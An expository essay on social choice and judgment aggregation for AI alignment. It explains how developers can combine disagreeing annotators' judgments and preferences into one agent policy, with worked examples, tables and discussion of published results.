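Suppose developers showed a finished policy to its contributors and none of them endorsed it. Whether the developers should change it depends on which of the four failures the contributors found and on why the developers consulted them.

### Everyone's second choice

Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which two moral theories disagree about three actions. It works equally well with two people:

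| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to person 1 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Value to person 2 | 100 | 99 | 0 |

Action 2 is nobody's favourite, so an agent that takes it has an unmatched policy. But each person gives up only one point by accepting it. If the agent tossed a coin to decide whose favourite to follow, each person could expect only 50 points. Both would prefer action 2, even if one person's points measure something quite different from the other's. A developer who insisted on always matching somebody would give both a worse deal.

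A policy is therefore neither good nor bad just because it is unmatched. The response that every annotator ranked second was unmatched, and that was no fault in it; Bradley–Terry scored it highest. But if action 2 were worth only 40 to each person, both would prefer the coin toss.

Having a supporter doesn't make an action acceptable. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an action that shuts down the internet for ever. Only one theory, with a credence of 0.1 per cent, recommends it. An agent that picked a theory at random at every step, in proportion to credence, would always do something that some theory recommends, but it would have a 63 per cent chance of shutting down the internet within 1,000 steps if that action stayed available.

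Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that combining moral judgments can produce a policy "misaligned with every group". Their main case has no middle option. Suppose three groups each accept only one answer, and each accepts a different one. A policy that treats the groups equally gives each answer a third of the time, so every group finds its answer unacceptable two thirds of the time.

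In a softer version, each group values its own answer at 1 and the others at 0.1, and wants an average of at least 0.4. With three groups, a policy that gives each group's answer equally often just meets that threshold. With four, the average falls to 0.325 and the policy satisfies none of them. An answer that everybody valued at 0.5 would satisfy any number of groups, but Habib and colleagues assume that no such answer exists.

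Another assumption is that each answer the policy might give is acceptable to at least one group, so no answer is rejected by all of them. In the three-group case the policy isn't Pareto-dominated either, since making one group's answer more likely makes another's less likely. "Misaligned with every group" here means that each group objects to something the policy might do. A chatbot could please each group in 999 situations out of 1,000, fail each group in a different situation, and still count as misaligned with all of them.

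The equal split also needs a separate justification. In the three-group case, every way of dividing the probability among the three answers gives the same total acceptance, including always giving one group's answer. Habib and colleagues cite a theorem about strategic voting to present the equal split as the policy that maximises welfare, but it comes from a commitment to equality. Their simpler result, that no single policy can respect everybody's absolute limits when those limits conflict, is more secure.

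### The safe drug

Sometimes people should choose an option that everybody knows is not the best available. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, discusses the philosopher Frank Jackson's example of Jill, a doctor treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, although she knows that one of the others would be better.

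Now suppose that Jill asks two colleagues. One is certain that B is the cure, and the other is certain that C is. Each tells her not to settle for A, so both reject A. If she has no reason to trust one more than the other, A is still the right prescription.

The advisers agree that some drug is better than A, but they don't all agree that any particular drug is. Pareto domination requires agreement about a particular alternative. Without it, a developer may know that some contributor's policy would do better than a cautious composite and still have good reason to keep the composite.

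Fred Feldman rejects this reading of the case. He holds that the right action is whichever would in fact turn out best, so prescribing A would be wrong. Mason thinks the example alone cannot refute him, but argues on other grounds that rightness depends on what a reasonable person in Jill's position would believe. Both standards are useful. If a blood test later shows that B was the cure, Jill can use Feldman's standard to say that B would have been the right drug, and learn from it. But she couldn't have used his standard when she wrote the prescription, and developers can't use it when they release a policy.

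### Answering for reasons

List and Pettit argue that a group that wants others to hold it to its reasons may have to adopt a view that its members individually reject. Suppose their imaginary party, having voted for tax cuts and higher defence spending, has also promised to balance the budget. To be consistent, it must then cut other spending, even if most members oppose doing so. If it simply followed the majority on that question, it could not keep all its commitments, and nobody could rely on its word.

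Pettit connects this with democratic accountability. Bovens and Rabinowicz explain in *Democracy and Argument* that a group that votes on its reasons, rather than only on its conclusion, puts those reasons on the record, where citizens can challenge them one at a time.

This is a strong argument against incoherence. If a chatbot declines one wording of a legal question and answers another, no reason the developer offers for one reply will fit the other. The argument gives much weaker support to a policy that everyone rejects, because consistency requires the group to give something up but doesn't determine what. The party could also regain consistency by reversing its tax cut, and the agent that deleted a file against the wishes of all three annotators could have withdrawn its acceptance of one of the conditions.

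Annotators also differ from a political party in that most have never met and they have made no promises together. The developer has to answer to users for what the system does, so the developer, rather than the annotators, needs consistent reasons.

### When nobody gains

A good compromise gives one person less so that another can have more, but a Pareto-dominated policy gives everyone less than some alternative would. If the contributors' preferences are what counts, the developers should switch to that alternative. Nothing A or B wanted justifies "collect, then publish", and neither contributor gets anything from the agent that stands still between their two goals.

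A policy that everyone rejects is nearly as hard to excuse. If the agent could leave the task undone, and every contributor would prefer that, the rejected policy is also Pareto-dominated. The case is more difficult when the agent has to do something that affects two people, and each finds only their own plan acceptable. A compromise that both reject may then be fairer than giving one of them everything, though giving them separate agents would be better still if the task allows it.

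These arguments apply only if the developers know what the contributors really prefer and nobody else's interests are at stake. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say they would, but the same users might oppose such a chatbot once they considered the law and writers' interests. Even if every user preferred a chatbot that could generate these stories, one that refused would not thereby be a bad one, because the copyright holders were not asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers might give those holders a veto.

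Unanimous preferences can also rest on contradictory beliefs. Suppose an agent runs a shop for two partners and can sign a supply contract. In a wet summer, the contract would earn partner A 10 and cost partner B 12. In a dry summer, it would earn B 10 and cost A 12. A is 90 per cent sure that the summer will be wet, and B is 90 per cent sure that it will be dry. Each expects to gain

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8

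so both want the agent to sign, and by their stated preferences refusing is Pareto-dominated. Yet the contract is worthwhile for A only if the chance of a wet summer is above 55 per cent, and for B only if it is below 45 per cent. No single forecast makes it a good deal for both. Whatever the weather, one partner will lose more than the other gains.

Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people agree on a conclusion for reasons that cannot all be correct. It is an exception to the rule that a dominated policy is a bad one, so an agent that declined the contract could defend its choice. The partners might reply that they are entitled to bet against each other. The exception doesn't apply when people agree about the facts. A and B rank "collect, then publish" last because of what it does, not because they disagree about its consequences. Harsanyi's theorem, which Pitis used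 in his proof about discount factors, also requires everyone to share the same beliefs, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note.

### What the annotators were asked to do

Whose rejection of a policy matters depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators play. When they extend the developers' own judgments, the developers' endorsement is the one that matters. Coyne says that developers have no reason to defer to an annotator they think is mistaken. A policy can therefore be exactly what the developers wanted even if every annotator dislikes it, and the annotators' approval doesn't make it a success. If the developers' own views are consistent, incoherence is still a warning sign, because it suggests that training has failed to capture those views. Coyne considers this role suitable for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral.

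When annotators supply evidence about facts, the main question is whether the policy gets the facts right. Bovens and Rabinowicz ask whether the court is more likely to get them right by voting on the issues or by voting on the verdict. In their example, a university should give a lecturer tenure only if both their teaching and research are good enough.

Suppose that each requirement has a 50 per cent chance of being met, independently of the other, and that each voter judges each requirement correctly 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas then give these chances of a correct decision:

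| | Separate votes on the requirements | One vote on tenure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 voters | 71% | 73% |
| 101 voters | 98% | 75% |

The large group does badly with a single vote for the reason List's calculations showed. Each voter has only a 36 per cent chance of judging both requirements correctly, so a majority will almost certainly reject the quarter of candidates who are fully qualified.

With three voters, the single vote has a slight advantage because a voter's two mistakes can cancel out. A voter who wrongly approves of a candidate's teaching and wrongly disapproves of the research will still correctly vote no. This advantage depends on voters being few and unreliable, and on most candidates being unqualified. If three voters are each right 90 per cent of the time, separate votes give the right result 97 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the single vote.

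If the group also has to be right about both requirements, voting on them separately always does better. With three voters who are each 60 per cent accurate on each requirement, separate votes get both right 42 per cent of the time, while a majority of the voters are individually right about both 30 per cent of the time. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, object that this comparison counts a group as wrong whenever no complete set of judgments has an absolute majority. When they let the most popular set win instead, separate votes still did better.

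Being right for the right reasons isn't always important. If a council refuses to build a harbour because it wrongly thinks the project would be unprofitable, when the real problem is damage to a marine reserve, it has still made the correct decision. But a job applicant turned down for a false reason can contest the decision, even if there was a good reason to choose someone else.

By the same reasoning, a unanimous rejection, like that of the file deletion, can be mistaken. Suppose again that each condition is as likely to hold as not and that errors are independent. If two out of three annotators say that a condition holds, as they did for each condition of the deletion, the chance that they are right equals the accuracy of a single annotator. The chance that all three conditions hold is that accuracy cubed, or 22 per cent for annotators who are right 60 per cent of the time and 73 per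 cent for those who are right 90 per cent of the time. Accurate annotators can therefore all reject the deletion and probably be wrong. The agent might still keep the file, since losing a needed file usually does more harm than storing a useless one.

Annotators can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, for instance whether people find it offensive to quote the swear words in a popular song. If 60 per cent do, that percentage is the finding, and Coyne argues that developers should keep it instead of reducing it to a yes. Such a result normally matches nobody's opinion, as with an accurate opinion poll.

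Rejection of a policy by every annotator matters most when the annotators have authority. Coyne argues that no annotator has authority just from doing the job. A group may gain it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers agree to be bound by its decisions. Coyne recommends using such groups for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer.

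A group with authority can legitimately settle on a compromise that no member likes best. Coyne notes that majority rule can give even the losing side a reason to accept a result, particularly if it has other chances to win. But if every member rejects the assembled policy, there is no winning side whose support could justify it. A legislature can vote down a bill whose clauses it approved one by one. Annotators usually get no final vote, so their approval of the parts is poor grounds for saying they authorised the whole.

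Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company presents its annotators as independent representatives or experts while keeping much of the control. For example, if the company removes annotators who disagree with it, the remaining group can't speak for the public, and the company is still responsible for a policy that the public rejects.

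## Rules that restore consistent judgments

Each way around List and Pettit's theorem drops one of its conditions, and the deletion example shows what is lost as a result. Annotators A, B and C all want to keep the file, but for different reasons. A denies that it is a duplicate, B denies that a backup exists, and C denies that the owner consents.

### Voting on the reasons or on the verdict

*Premise-based voting* takes a majority vote on each condition and derives the verdict from the agreed rule. This method led to the file being deleted, and it violates systematicity. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) explains that it is quick to compute and always consistent if the conditions can hold in any combination.

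But voting on each condition separately rewards dishonest votes. Suppose A cares only about saving the file. A believes that a backup exists but votes "no" on that condition, which then fails by two votes to one, so the agent keeps the file. Dietrich and List (2005) show in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* that people who care about getting the reasons right have no motive to do this. If everyone cares only about the verdict, strategic voting leads to the same verdict as a direct vote on it. Most people may then get the verdict they wanted, but the record of reasons is false and the group loses the accuracy that separate votes can provide. Endriss and colleagues prove that finding a successful lie can be computationally very hard, though it is easy for A with only three conditions.

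In *conclusion-based voting*, the annotators vote only on whether to delete the file. They vote three to nothing against, so the agent keeps it. With an odd number of voters and a single yes-or-no question, more than half of them hold the winning view, so it can't be unmatched or rejected by all. Nobody gains by lying. Dietrich and List prove that a method is safe from such lies if it satisfies independence and extra support never counts against an answer. Both conditions are also necessary if the method has to handle every possible set of individual judgments.

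This method gives up completeness. The group has no view on duplicates, backups or consent, so a developer can't tell the owner which condition failed or apply the group's reasons to the next file. The original problem also returns when several verdicts are linked. Opening a port, turning off logging and admitting guests were all verdicts, and the majority votes on them together exposed the server.

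### Settling questions in a fixed order

A group can also decide its questions one at a time. It follows the majority on each question unless its earlier answers already imply an answer, which it then accepts. List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, calls this a *priority-to-the-past* process. It can't produce a contradiction, but it violates independence, since the answer to a later question may depend on votes about earlier ones.

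In the deletion example, the group overrules the majority on whichever question comes last. If the verdict is last, the agent has already accepted all three conditions and must delete the file. If consent is last, the agent has already accepted "duplicate", "backup exists" and "do not delete", so it must conclude that the owner doesn't consent, although two of the three annotators think the owner does. Six of the 24 possible orders lead to deletion.

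Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the outcome without changing anyone's mind. List proves that the outcome of any such process can depend on the order if the process accepts every possible set of individual judgments, treats people equally and answers every question. Even when the order is fixed in advance, people may gain by voting dishonestly on early questions to control later ones.

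There can be a good reason to settle questions in a particular order. A court may have to follow precedent, and a company may have made promises that it can't easily withdraw. The order in which annotation questions happen to appear on a screen has no such justification.

### The closest consistent set of judgments

The *distance-based rule* looks at all the questions together. The distance H(J, J′) between two sets of judgments is the number of questions they answer differently. If the annotators' sets are J₁ to Jₙ, the rule chooses a consistent set J that makes this total as small as possible:

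H(J, J₁) + H(J, J₂) + … + H(J, Jₙ)

For the deletion example, some of the totals are:

| Group's judgments | Distance to A | To B | To C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold, delete | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Not a duplicate, keep (A's view) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No backup, keep (B's view) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No consent, keep (C's view) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No condition holds, keep | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

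Sets that deny exactly two conditions total 5, so the annotators' own views tie for the lowest total. The agent keeps the file, although a tie-break has to decide which condition it considers unmet. The same protection applies to any rule that simply requires every condition to be met. If everyone rejects the deletion, at least one person denies some condition. In the set that accepts every condition and the deletion, changing that condition and the verdict to "no" lowers the total by twice the number of people who deny the condition.

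When the questions are linked in more complicated ways, the rule can produce a result that every annotator rejects. Suppose three annotators all want an agent to send a newsletter. Sending it requires exactly one of three headlines, one of three pictures, one of three layouts and one of three sending times, while not sending it requires choosing none of them. The three annotators each want a different option for every choice. If "send" and each of the 12 options count as yes-or-no questions, not sending differs from each annotator's view on five questions, or 15 in total. Sending the newsletter exactly as one annotator wants it differs from each of the other two views on eight questions, or 16 in total, and mixing their choices also gives 16. The rule picks the smallest total, so the newsletter isn't sent.

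*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) lists several rules with this defect and three without it. One of the three, the *ranked-agenda rule*, settles the questions with the largest majorities first and skips any answer that would contradict those already accepted. It would accept "send" at once because the vote is unanimous, and it would keep the file in the deletion example.

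The distance-based rule also gives up independence, so its result depends on which questions the developers include. In the contract case, the three judges' views tie with a total of 4 each, and the lowest total wins. Suppose the court adds the question "Must the defendant pay?", which has the same answer as "Is the defendant liable?" The view that the defendant is liable now totals 6 and the other two views total 5 each, so liability loses. If the court instead splits each of the other two issues into two equivalent questions, liability wins with a total of 6 against 7 for each of the other views. Mongin points out that independence protects a group against people adding or removing questions to change an answer. A rubric with five items on style and one on safety would have a similar bias.

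The other drawback is the computation required. Endriss and colleagues prove that finding the closest consistent set is complete for a class called Θ₂ᵖ. This makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems, which no known method solves quickly in every large case. The difficulty matters little for a typical rubric, since ten independent criteria and one verdict allow only 1,024 consistent sets, and a computer can check them all. A policy with hundreds of linked decisions can allow far too many to check.

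### Adopting one annotator's whole view

In the deletion example, the closest sets were all views that some annotator held. Endriss and Grandi, in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voter*, propose choosing only among such views. Their *average-voter rule* adopts the view with the smallest total distance to everybody's, and their *majority-voter rule* adopts the view closest to the majority answers to the separate questions. Both can be computed quickly even with many questions. The selected person can change from case to case, so neither rule is a dictatorship in the theorem's sense, but both give up independence.

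When every annotator's judgments are consistent, only a rule that copies one annotator's whole view can guarantee a consistent result for every possible set of links between the questions. Because the result is one annotator's view, at least one person accepts all of it. In the deletion example, A, B and C tie, and the agent keeps the file whichever of them it copies. It would also send the newsletter.

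The person it copies may still be unusual. In one of Endriss and Grandi's examples, 23 people answer five questions:

| Number of people | Answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | no, yes, yes, yes, yes |
| 2 | yes, no, no, no, no |
| 10 | no, yes, yes, no, no |
| 10 | no, no, no, yes, yes |

The majority answer to every question is "no". The group of two holds the view closest to this, so the majority-voter rule adopts it, even though the other 21 people disagree with its only "yes". Its total distance to everyone's view is 65. The average-voter rule picks the view of one of the two large groups, which has a total distance of 48. Under either rule, the total distance is always less than twice that of the best consistent set, unless the best set's distance is zero.

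Copying one person also copies that person's mistakes. An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time will make about 15 errors in 150 answers, whereas majority votes among three such annotators would be wrong about four times if their errors were independent. The rule also requires annotators who have answered every question, and few annotation projects have any.

The five methods compare as follows:

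| Method | Condition given up | The file | Can everyone reject the result? | Can it match nobody's view? | Can lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Systematicity | Deleted | Yes | Yes | Yes, for people who care about the verdict |
| Conclusion-based | Completeness | Kept | No, for a single verdict | No, for a single verdict | No |
| Fixed order | Independence | Depends on the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
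| Distance-based | Independence | Kept | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative annotator | Independence | Kept | No | No | Yes |

Lying may matter less for paid annotators than for legislators, because many annotators have no stake in what the agent does. The developer often does have a stake, and also writes the questions and sets their order.

### When annotators line up

Majority voting on every question gives consistent judgments if the annotators' views have a structure that List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls *unidimensional alignment*. This means the annotators can be placed in a line so that, for every question, everyone who answers "yes" is on one side and everyone who answers "no" is on the other. The "yes" side may differ from question to question.

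Suppose five annotators judge another file:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate? | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Backup exists? | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Owner consents? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Delete? | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

The majority answers are the same as those of annotator 3, who stands in the middle. This always happens with an odd number of people, because a majority that starts at one end of the line and includes more than half of it must include the middle person. If that person's judgments are consistent, so are the group's. With an even number, the group accepts whatever the middle two agree on and ties on the remaining questions.

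The original three annotators can't be ordered on a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who deny it. A is the only one who denies that the file is a duplicate, so A would have to be at one end. B and C would each have to be at an end for the same reason, but a line has only two ends.

Requiring alignment avoids the impossibility by giving up universal domain, since it rules out panels like this one. List proves that on aligned judgments, majority voting is the only method that meets the theorem's other conditions, except that it leaves ties undecided. Alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. If a hundred people are perfectly aligned, one careless click can break the alignment without making the majority answers inconsistent.

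List suggests that discussion could produce such a line if it leads people to agree on what they disagree about, even if they still disagree on the answers. If annotators differ only in how cautious they are, and each question has its own level of caution at which people switch from "yes" to "no", their answers will line up. This is plausible for questions about acceptable risk, but less so for A, B and C, who disagree about three separate facts and would do better to check whether there is a backup.

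Discussion or clearer instructions can also increase agreement without improving the judgments. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five model judges disagreed most. On SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement with human ratings did not improve. The judges were language models, so the result only suggests what might happen with people.

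A developer could instead recruit only annotators whose views already fit on one line. If the line runs from strict to relaxed on everything, this would exclude someone who is strict about privacy but relaxed about swearing. The panel might be adequate for applying a company's own standards, but the developer couldn't claim that it represents the public, since many people hold such mixed views.

List's own generalization doesn't require the developer to exclude anyone. If privacy and swearing have no logical connection, the annotators can be lined up separately for each topic. The majority answers are then consistent within each topic and so overall. But the middle person may differ between topics, so the complete policy may match nobody's views.

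### Rating model behaviour by criteria

Developers already use versions of the first two methods. They use conclusion-based voting when several annotators say only which answer is better overall and the majority decides. They use premise-based voting when annotators vote on each rubric item and a formula turns the results into a score.

Premise-based voting needs a formula that everyone has agreed on, and many rubrics don't contain one. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with two travel plans that pass different criteria. The rubric allows a range of weights for those criteria, and either plan can win depending on which weights the judge picks. Better judgments on each criterion can't solve this, because someone still has to decide how to weigh the criteria against each other, and if nobody does so openly, the judge does it without telling anyone.

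*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* has the expert votes needed to compare these methods, both overall and on each criterion, but uses them to evaluate model judges. The best single model judge agreed with the experts' overall majority 75.3 per cent of the time, while a majority vote among three model judges agreed 69.2 per cent of the time. One well-chosen judge can do better than a panel, but this comparison doesn't test the representative-voter rules, which would have to pick the judge without seeing the experts' answers.

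When a model judges a whole rubric in one response, its earlier verdicts may influence later ones, which can accidentally create something like a fixed order. Liao and colleagues cite work in which judging each item in a separate call gave better results. Separate calls remove the effect of order, along with any influence that would keep linked answers consistent.

No published trial appears to have tested distance-based or representative-voter rules on people's ratings of model behaviour. DICES-350 would be a convenient first dataset because its raters all answered the same questions. Meanwhile, developers who use rubrics could add one question asking each annotator for an overall verdict. In the deletion example, the answers would have shown that the agent should ask the owner before doing anything.

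## Ways to choose one policy for people who disagree

An overall verdict on one answer or one file still covers only a small part of what an agent does. Other methods compare complete policies, so they can account for how one action changes the value of another. These methods differ mainly in how much information they require about each person.

### Turning rewards into rankings of policies

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) assumes that each person has a reward for every action in every situation. Developers might infer these rewards from demonstrations, but they can't infer the right scale, because doubling all of a person's rewards doesn't change which policies that person prefers. Adding up the rewards would therefore favour whoever had the largest numbers. Voting rules avoid this problem because they use only rankings, but even a small task has far too many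 policies to list and rank.

Their solution is to describe a policy by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Take the agent that prepares reports, and suppose it always knows whether it is holding personal data. Here are two policies over 100 runs:

| | One coin toss between A's plan and B's plan | A separate coin toss at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Collect personal data | 50 | 50 |
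| Collect none | 50 | 50 |
| Holding data, deliver encrypted | 50 | 25 |
| Holding data, publish openly | 0 | 25 |
| No data, deliver encrypted | 0 | 25 |
| No data, publish openly | 50 | 25 |

Both policies collect data half the time and publish half the time, but only the second ever publishes personal data.

Each list of frequencies is a point in a space with one dimension for every pair of situation and action. The frequencies must be consistent with one another, since the agent can't be holding data more often than it has collected it. The points that meet these constraints form a solid with flat faces, the *state-action occupancy polytope*. A person's total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so policies that are equally good for that person lie on a flat slice through the solid. A policy's rank is the share of the solid's volume on the worse side of its slice. A rank of 0.9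 means the person prefers this policy to 90 per cent of all possible policies. Changing the scale of the rewards doesn't move the slice, so the rank stays the same.

Developers can then use familiar voting rules. The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest sum of ranks. Approval voting picks a policy whose rank meets a threshold, such as 0.9, for as many people as possible. The *max-quantile* rule picks the policy whose lowest rank is highest. A fourth method lets any group block a share of the policies equal to its share of the population. With four people, each in turn removes about a quarter of the original volume, starting with the policies they like least, and the agent gets a policy from what remains. When several policies qualify under one of these rules, developers can take the one with the highest total reward. It can't be Pareto-dominated, because a policy that was better for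 everyone would also qualify and would have a higher total.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, for everybody. The hardest case is one in which each person wants to avoid a different action. With three people and three actions, an equal mix gives each person a rank of 44 per cent, and no policy does better for all three. (The published proof has each person *wanting* a different action, but the equal mix then gives each of them 56 per cent. Reversing the rewards repairs the argument.)

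A policy with a rank of 37 per cent may still be poor, since most of the volume may consist of nearly aimless policies. The max-quantile rule often does much better, but a person could still reject a policy that beats 99 per cent of the alternatives. Volume also depends on how developers list the actions. Suppose two people want different actions in a single situation. The max-quantile rule chooses a policy that takes each action half the time. If the developers list the first action twice under slightly different names, the chosen policy takes it 71 per cent of the time.

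Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five simulated people cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties for incidents had randomly different scales. Maximising total reward almost ignored one person and scored 0.44 on the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximising the worst-off person's reward scored 0.29, and the Borda and max-quantile rules both scored about 0.02. With ten people who cared about overlapping sets of warehouses, the gap was smaller, with total reward scoring 0.20 and max-quantile 0.06. Much of the advantage of the Borda and max-quantile rules comes from the mismatched scales, and the experiment didn't include the simple alternative of rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 before adding them.

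Some of these rules are very hard to compute in the worst case, but each took less than ten minutes here, with 243 situations and six actions. Alamdari and colleagues say going beyond thousands of people, situations or actions will require better algorithms.

### Maximising average reward

If the rewards are on a common scale, developers can choose the policy with the highest average reward. This policy can't be Pareto-dominated, because any policy that everyone preferred would have a higher average. If everyone's reward has a positive weight in the average, the policy can't be weakly dominated either, since a gain for one person with no loss to the others would also raise the average.

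By this standard, NNN is the best outcome for the three voters who each care most about defeating one proposal. It is worth 3 to each of them, while YYY is worth 2. Each voter's value for an outcome is the sum of their values for the three proposals, so maximising the total on each proposal separately gives the same result. But "Collect, then publish" needs rewards for complete runs, because the value of one step depends on the other.

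If developers multiply all of one person's rewards by the wrong factor, they only change that person's weight. The chosen policy may be unfair, as it was in the warehouses, but it is still undominated. Errors that vary between actions are worse, because they can reverse the person's ranking of the actions.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for averaging rewards instead of protecting the worst-off person. Comparisons reveal only the gaps between a person's rewards. Suppose option X is worth 3 to Ann and 0 to Ben, and option Y is worth 1 to each. Y is better for the worst-off person. But if Ben's rewards were 10 for X and 11 for Y, he would make the same choices, and X would be better for the worst-off person. X has the higher average reward in both cases.

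Averages can also favour a polarising option over a compromise. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three people want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Ordinary training on comparisons favours medium summaries, which the researchers call "mediocrity promotion". But a chatbot that always writes long summaries gives two of the three people no benefit. Switching from any of the three lengths to another would make someone worse off, so the choice depends on whether strong preferences should outweigh broad acceptability.

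### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Developers usually have comparisons from unnamed annotators, not rewards. Suppose the three voters compare "yes" and "no" on one proposal, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Two of them value "yes" 1 point more than "no", so each picks it 73 per cent of the time. The third values "yes" 3 points less than "no" and picks it 5 per cent of the time. Across all three voters, "yes" wins 50.3 per cent of the comparisons, although "no" has the higher average reward. The same happens on every proposal, so a system that fits pooled comparisons would choose YYY. If the voters had compared complete outcomes, they would have picked NNN over YYY 73 per cent of the time.

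More anonymous labels for each proposal wouldn't help. A population in which everybody values "yes" about 0.01 points more than "no" would also pick "yes" 50.3 per cent of the time, and in that population "yes" really is better on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average reward from such data.

Knowing which labels came from the same person helps tell the two populations apart. If each person judges the proposal twice, with independent errors, the two answers match about 50 per cent of the time in the nearly indifferent population and 71 per cent among the three voters. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same annotator to estimate how much people's rewards vary, and correct the training method accordingly. This brings the result closer to the average but may not reach it, partly because people with gaps of 10 and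 20 points both make the same choice nearly every time. According to work surveyed by Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences under stronger assumptions.

If every type of person labels every pair, an exact method is to use only the cases where all the types agree. In those cases, the odds of "yes" over "no" are e raised to the sum of the types' reward gaps. For the three voters the sum is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, so "no" wins 73 per cent of the unanimous cases. But the voters agree only 9 per cent of the time, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method of this kind that finds the right policy has to discard the disagreements. Developers can avoid this waste by fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the models, which takes more training and storage.

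They tested the exact method on an eight-billion-parameter language model with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The trained policy's ranking of responses matched the average reward in 71.7 per cent of test cases, against 67.4 per cent after ordinary training.

Anonymous data are enough in one special case. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that strong objections are no more common than equally strong enthusiasm. The response with the higher average reward is then exactly the one that a majority prefers. The method fits scores that agree with as many labels as possible, regardless of how far apart the scores are. In a simulation that did not assume symmetry, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. The assumption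 fails for the three voters, because the only strong preference among them is an objection.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another approach uses majority comparisons directly, without converting them into rewards. In Mishra's example of a Condorcet cycle, output 1 beats output 2 by 10 percentage points, output 2 beats output 3 by 50, and output 3 beats output 1 by 40. Any single choice loses to something. A *maximal lottery* is a random choice that no option or other lottery beats by majority on average. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two:

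| | Probability | Average margin of the lottery against it |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 50% | 0.4 × (−10) + 0.1 × 40 = 0 |
| Output 2 | 40% | 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 0 |
| Output 3 | 10% | 0.5 × (−40) + 0.4 × 50 = 0 |

Output 1 comes up most often, although Bradley–Terry scores put it last. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always picks it.

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people would prefer. They then train a policy in a game against other policies, often earlier versions of itself, which it wins when the model predicts that people would prefer its response. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent. For a single prompt, that policy is a maximal lottery if training omits the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

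Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on how much average reward these methods can lose in the worst case. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the formula for people's choices multiplies each reward gap by a number η. A higher η means more decisive annotators, whose choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are. When η is large, the best policy's average reward can be at least about η times that of the policy Borda-like training selects, and the proven upper limit on this ratio grows as η². A maximal lottery limits the ratio to about η/2, and no method that uses one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a lower limit. With η = 20, the worst-case ratio would be roughly 10 for the lottery and at least 20 for Borda-like training.

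Borda rankings of real opinions can also change with the alternatives offered, as they did for the poem and the story. Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of political groups from their answers to 1,519 survey questions. For 306 of those questions, changing how often each alternative appeared could change the Borda ranking. Adding exact copies of an option doesn't affect a maximal lottery in this way, though adding near-copies can.

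A maximal lottery never picks an option if everyone prefers another, but everyone can still prefer some other option to the lottery itself. In Ecoffet and Lehman's example, two people have different favourites, and a compromise is worth 99 out of 100 to both. Every majority comparison is a tie, so tossing a coin between the two favourites is a maximal lottery, although both people would prefer the compromise.

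### Randomising separately at each step

A and B disagree about both steps of preparing the report, so each step is a tie, and a fair coin toss is a maximal lottery for each. If the agent tosses separately for each step, it both collects personal data and publishes it in a quarter of its runs. A maximal lottery over complete plans would never choose this plan, because both annotators prefer every other plan to it. Separate lotteries can therefore still produce a plan that nobody endorses.

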